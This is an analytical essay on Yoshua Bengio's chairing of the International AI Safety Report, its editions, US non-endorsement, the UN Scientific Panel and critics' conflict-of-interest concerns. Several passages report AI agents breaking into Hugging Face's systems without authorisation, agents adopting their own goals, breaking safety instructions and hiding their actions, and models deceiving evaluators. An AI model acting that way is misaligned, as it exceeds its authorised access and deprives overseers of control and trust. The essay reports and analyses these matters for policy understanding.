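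New evidence did not settle economists' disagreement about AI's effect on jobs. It showed no effect on overall employment, but demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Optimists can point to the overall figure, but pessimists can reply that employers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so young people would be affected first and overall employment would fall later.

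The writers also counted twelve companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. In these documents, companies make advance commitments of the kind the January 2025 report had described, such as restricting access to a dangerous model or delaying its release. The second Key Update lists twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, but no Chinese companies.

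The number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in a year, which is progress, but most of the commitments are voluntary. One study in the second Key Update found that companies had kept earlier promises inconsistently, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Companies also often fail to explain in their frameworks how a capability would lead to harm, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether they have set their limits in the right place.

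### Half an hour or several hours

According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. The press release from Bengio's office, which PR Newswire distributed the same day, described software tasks that would take "multiple hours". Both statements are correct, but they refer to different success rates.

Researchers first measure how long each task takes a human professional. They then test an agent on the tasks and find the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. The best agents of 2025 could manage tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only 25 to 30 minutes at 80%. The writers treated 80% as "reliably", while the press release did not mention a rate.

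Even an 80% success rate is low for many jobs. Suppose an agent's success rate falls along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the logarithm of task length increases. The two known points, 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at about 125 minutes, then imply that the agent would reach 95% only on tasks of about four minutes or less. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows why an agent that can sometimes do an afternoon's work may still need constant checking.

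Both figures are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that the 80% length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow 3.3-fold in a year, to about an hour and a half by the end of 2026, and the 50% length would reach about seven hours. The first Key Update reported that the 50% length had recently grown faster than that, from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Today's agents often finish tasks of a day or more, so growth has probably been faster than the seven-month trend predicted.

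The edition also listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do. AI has since done two of them: carrying out projects of several days independently and solving mathematical problems that require new insight.

### The American refusal

The January 2025 report named the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the new edition but declined to sign the final version.

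"Signing" is a loose word here, because the 2024 rules never required governments to endorse the text. The United States withheld its name. The second Key Update, in November 2025, listed thirty countries with a representative on the Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists twenty-nine, and the United States is not among them. Bengio commented mildly that when it comes to understanding AI, "the greater the consensus around the world ...".

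The US government has not publicly explained its decision, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general, as it did that January with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

Other American statements from the time fit either explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said at a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). At the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he criticised AI policy that focused on "safety and speculative risks", according to New India Abroad. The Report, however, has no governing power and makes no policy recommendations.

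The United States did endorse the summit's Delhi Declaration, which Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took as a sign that it might support voluntary cooperation. In June, a State Department official saw value in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Because the United States endorsed a voluntary declaration but not a scientific summary of risks, my guess is that it may dislike the subject more than the international format. Its decision not to endorse the summary may also have had a more ordinary cause.

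The refusal did little damage to the science, since researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other American universities still worked on the edition and the main American AI companies reviewed it. It did more political damage, because the government with the most power over those companies can now say it never supported the findings.

### The Delhi summit and the future of the series

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase the Report, and according to the press release, the findings would inform the discussions. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised the Report's treatment of model tests and companies' advance safety commitments. He also wrote that safety in India and the Global South depended on fair access to computing power and data. The 2026 edition no longer had a section on unequal access.

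Any influence on the summit's outcome is harder to find. Brookings described a summit whose focus had moved from safety to the spread of AI and economic development. Kratsios welcomed the same change in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalling that Vice President J.D. Vance had called for a turn "from safety to opportunity" in Paris a year earlier. The Indian government had endorsed the Report, as France had in 2025, but both countries hosted summits that were mainly about other subjects.

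No Key Update has been confirmed since February 2026. *Second key update* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry last updated on 1 June 2026, still described the November publication as the second of two. The 2026 edition's evidence stops in December 2025, so the report is again going out of date between editions, which the updates were supposed to prevent.

The UK government has said that "future reports" will appear on the project's own website, which suggests it expects the series to continue. No source confirms a third edition, a publication date or who would chair it. Both full editions came out shortly before a summit, and the next summit is in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

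## What Bengio says in his own name, and how it differs from the Report

The Report makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio makes many in his own name. He campaigns for stricter control of AI and leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Its main idea is "Scientist AI", an alternative to the increasingly autonomous agents that companies are racing to build. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio felt "desperate" three years earlier because he did not know how to fix the problem, but his work at LawZero has made him "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals.

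He also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, so he now speaks about AI risk in at least three capacities, and listeners can't always tell which one he is speaking in.

### Chair and researcher in one interview

Bengio kept his personal views separate from his role as Chair fairly well when the 2026 edition came out. The news site Transformer interviewed him for *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026) and marked where he stopped speaking as Chair.

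As Chair, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some leading models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness that researchers were testing them. He also argued that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. His example was a series of cyberattacks in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. In another interview at the launch, he said the evidence showed "no slowdown of advances over the last year".

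These remarks summarise the Report, but Bengio went slightly further when he told Transformer that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He was telling governments to act without saying how, which is about as far as a Chair can go under a rule against recommendations.

As a researcher, he said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, because each would want the others to follow rules, as with nuclear weapons. He worried that people were giving too little attention to concentration of power, since companies could use AI to create or protect monopolies and politicians could use it against their opponents. When asked whether researchers would solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, before AI transforms society, he answered "I really don't know", and he was not confident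 enough to retire and leave the work to others.

This doubt is compatible with what he told Fortune, because someone can be sure that safe AI is possible and still not know whether anybody will build it in time.

### Loss of control in the three editions

Loss of control is the best topic for comparing Bengio's views with the Report's, because it is central to his campaign and all three editions cover it. The table compares the executive summaries of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (the interim edition), the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 and the 2026 edition.

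| Edition | Description | Current AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Potential future scenarios" in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI, even if it is clearly causing harm | "Broad consensus" that it lacks the capabilities | Experts disagree about how plausible the scenarios are, when they might occur and how hard they would be to prevent |
| January 2025 | "Hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | The same "broad consensus" | Over the next several years, some experts consider it implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe |
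| February 2026 | The same definition, without the words "hypothetical future" | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | AI is improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously |

The changes between editions are small. The 2026 Report no longer calls the scenarios hypothetical, which makes them sound closer. But it also states flatly that current systems lack the capabilities, while earlier editions reported a broad consensus that they did. These summaries show little sign that Bengio pushed the text steadily towards alarm.

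### The UN Scientific Panel and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, five months after the second edition came out, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not authorised the breach. The UN Scientific Panel, not the Report, provided the first international scientific assessment of the breach.

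The UN General Assembly set up the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The Panel publishes short briefs on urgent subjects and an annual report that informs a UN meeting on AI governance.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider remit than the Report. It assesses the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and covers all non-military AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) covers health, education and child safety, for example. Bengio has the final say on the text of the Report, but he has less formal power on the Panel, which he co-chairs as one of forty members.

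Still, neither body prescribes policy, and the Panel's preliminary report describes much the same problem as the Report's "evidence dilemma". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the think tank Brookings, describes a policy dialogue whose participants saw international forums converging on the same AI risks, partly because of these two reports. However, the reports are not fully independent sources, since Bengio helped to lead both.

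The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September 2026. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), the most straightforward lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security would help only until agents learned to plan around it.

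Commenting as co-chair, Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The setting matters because much of the earlier evidence that models mislead their evaluators had come from laboratory studies.

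The OpenAI incident happened within eight months of the Report's February assessment of current systems, but it probably doesn't refute that assessment, because the Panel and the Report define loss of control differently. The Panel's definition requires only that people can't reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. The Report's definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. If agents ignored their instructions for a weekend and engineers then shut them down, the episode could meet the Panel's definition but not the Report's. People did stop the OpenAI agents, so the incident probably doesn't meet the Report's definition. It still weakens the February assessment, because agents that can break into another company's systems have some of the capabilities needed for a lasting loss of control.

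The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty about the future as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

### What Bengio added himself

Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio published *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026). The evidence had hardly changed in that time, so the differences between the brief and the speech must come mostly from his own judgement.

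In the speech, he called the dangers "real and imminent", a forecast the Panel had not made, although he added that the future was uncertain and debated. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He then set out a programme of regulation:

- Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require liability insurance.
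- Developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe, both to train and to release.
- Developers should monitor and report all security incidents.
- No company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm.

None of this is in the Report, and Bengio did not claim that it was. He did not mention the Report, the Panel or LawZero, so a delegate could not tell from the text which capacity he was speaking in. In July, according to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel's co-chairs had chosen not to make policy recommendations because doing so would politicise its work on evidence. Members are free to hold opinions, but if recommendations from the Panel would politicise that work, a co-chair's personal recommendations would also do so to some extent.

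Bengio had already called for heavier regulation in Paris in February 2025 and for an international agreement in February 2026, so the international rules he proposed were not a reaction to the incident. The incident gave him a better example and probably made him more urgent. A week before the speech, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for treaties. The headline is slightly stronger than the quotation, in which he said there was "a reason that companies are saying" that "we're losing control". He plainly agreed with the companies, though, and said people like him had long been expecting it.

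He went further on 8 October in an article for Transformer, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), where he referred to "the recent loss of control over AI agents" as something that had already happened. That usage fits the Panel's definition of loss of control better than the Report's. He asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies, and he rejected the argument that an American company has to win the race because otherwise a Chinese or less scrupulous one would.

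He also wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would justify any measure to prevent a catastrophe, whatever its drawbacks and however unlikely the catastrophe. It is also stricter than the standard in nuclear energy, an industry he wants AI to imitate, where some regulators tolerate a small risk of an accident. The Report leaves the acceptable level of risk to policymakers.

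His tone had not softened by 24 November, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). He was warning about where AI is heading, which doesn't contradict the Report's statement about the systems of 2025. But the Report did not say which future was most likely.

### Should a campaigner be Chair?

A chair with strong views can slant a scientific summary even if every statement in it is true. Bengio's powers over appointments, scope and wording make this possible. Small choices, such as which study opens a section or which risk gets its own heading, could all favor the same view without anyone intending it.

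He also has an institutional interest, because LawZero's case for public money is stronger if governments believe that AI is dangerous and that companies can't make it safe. In September 2026, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million, as RTL Today reported, and in October Bengio wrote of a plan to secure "billions more". Both countries nominate members of the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The award came seven months after the 2026 edition, so it can't have influenced that text, and nothing suggests that either government expected anything in return. But if Bengio chairs a third edition, two of the governments commenting on his drafts will also be funding his laboratory.

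Some critics think Bengio exaggerates the risks of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called fears of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S.", and Fortune reported in January 2026 that LeCun did not think today's systems posed catastrophic risks. The Report's own assessment of current AI was similar on loss of control. LeCun mainly disagrees with Bengio about the future, so his opposition is weak evidence that the Report is biased, though he would probably have chaired it very differently.

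Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, was harsher. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. Huang profits from the AI boom, which is a reason for caution about his view but doesn't make it wrong. His criticism doesn't apply to much of what Bengio says, though. That month, Bengio told AFP that the destruction of humanity was "an extreme" in a longer-term scenario, and that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious.

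Other critics think Bengio's fears distract from the people responsible for present harms. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that Bengio's concern with existential risk had shaped the UN Panel's definition of AI. The Panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act" and left out the people who design them and set their objectives. Salvaggio added that warnings about AI's terrifying power are free advertising for AI companies.

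The complaint about the definition is fair, but the link to Bengio is weak. By Salvaggio's own account, the OECD had removed the phrase "human-defined" from its definition of AI in 2023, long before the Panel existed. Bengio also blames people quite directly. He told the Security Council that the race resulted from "choices made by the companies themselves".

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a more careful criticism in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the Panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members, without explaining how it chose its priorities, and that it smoothed over disagreement. The Panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations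 of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is "not evidence of capture", and they do not doubt the members' integrity or single out Bengio.

On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The criticism applies to the Panel, not the Report, which has a different secretariat and different rules. It is also the opposite of the complaint about alarmism, since ties to the companies' funders would more likely make a panel too gentle with them, though the brief on OpenAI, published four days earlier, was not gentle. Still, readers can't judge such ties unless the UN discloses them in full.

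### How good the reply is

Bengio's defenders can first cite the disclaimer that the Report does not represent his views. The disclaimer prevents him from using the Report's authority to support his own opinions, but it can't show that those opinions were kept out of the text. Its wording also became weaker in the 2026 edition, changing from "does not represent" the Chair's views in the first two versions to "does not necessarily represent".

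The government nominees are a better safeguard. Experts from countries as different as China, Saudi Arabia and Germany read the drafts, and any of them can put an objection on record, as Ireland's nominee did over the tone in 2024. It would be hard to get a heavily slanted text past all of them without an objection, though they can't change the text themselves.

The sceptics among the contributors probably matter more. Arvind Narayanan has been a senior adviser on all three editions, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton colleague who shares much of his scepticism, was in the writing group for the last two. Writers have more influence than advisers because they draft the text. The two have argued that tests overstate what AI can do because "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day", as Salvaggio quotes them. The Report makes a similar point about the evaluation gap, though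 that doesn't prove that Kapoor or Narayanan put it there.

Their presence is not decisive either, because a list of contributors does not show whose arguments prevailed. Bengio appointed them, and he also appointed Stuart Russell and, from January 2025, Hinton, who share his fears.

The Report's text is the most convincing evidence against the claim that Bengio used it for his campaign. If he had, it should show in the treatment of loss of control. But all three executive summaries play down the danger from current systems, and the January 2025 summary includes the views of experts who find loss of control implausible.

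This reply is less convincing about the choice of subjects. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright and kept the frontier risks that Bengio campaigns on, the pattern that Tucker and colleagues criticised at the UN. But it also has no section on dependence on a few companies, although concentration of power is one of his main worries. The new scope only partly matched his concerns, so it is poor evidence that he shaped the Report to fit his own agenda.

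His interest in LawZero is harder to address, because a balanced text and a varied list of contributors don't remove it. The 2026 edition lists LawZero among his affiliations, but its front matter has no declarations of interest. The IPCC requires its scientists to disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, and the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations. The Report could easily adopt either practice, and Bengio could keep both jobs.
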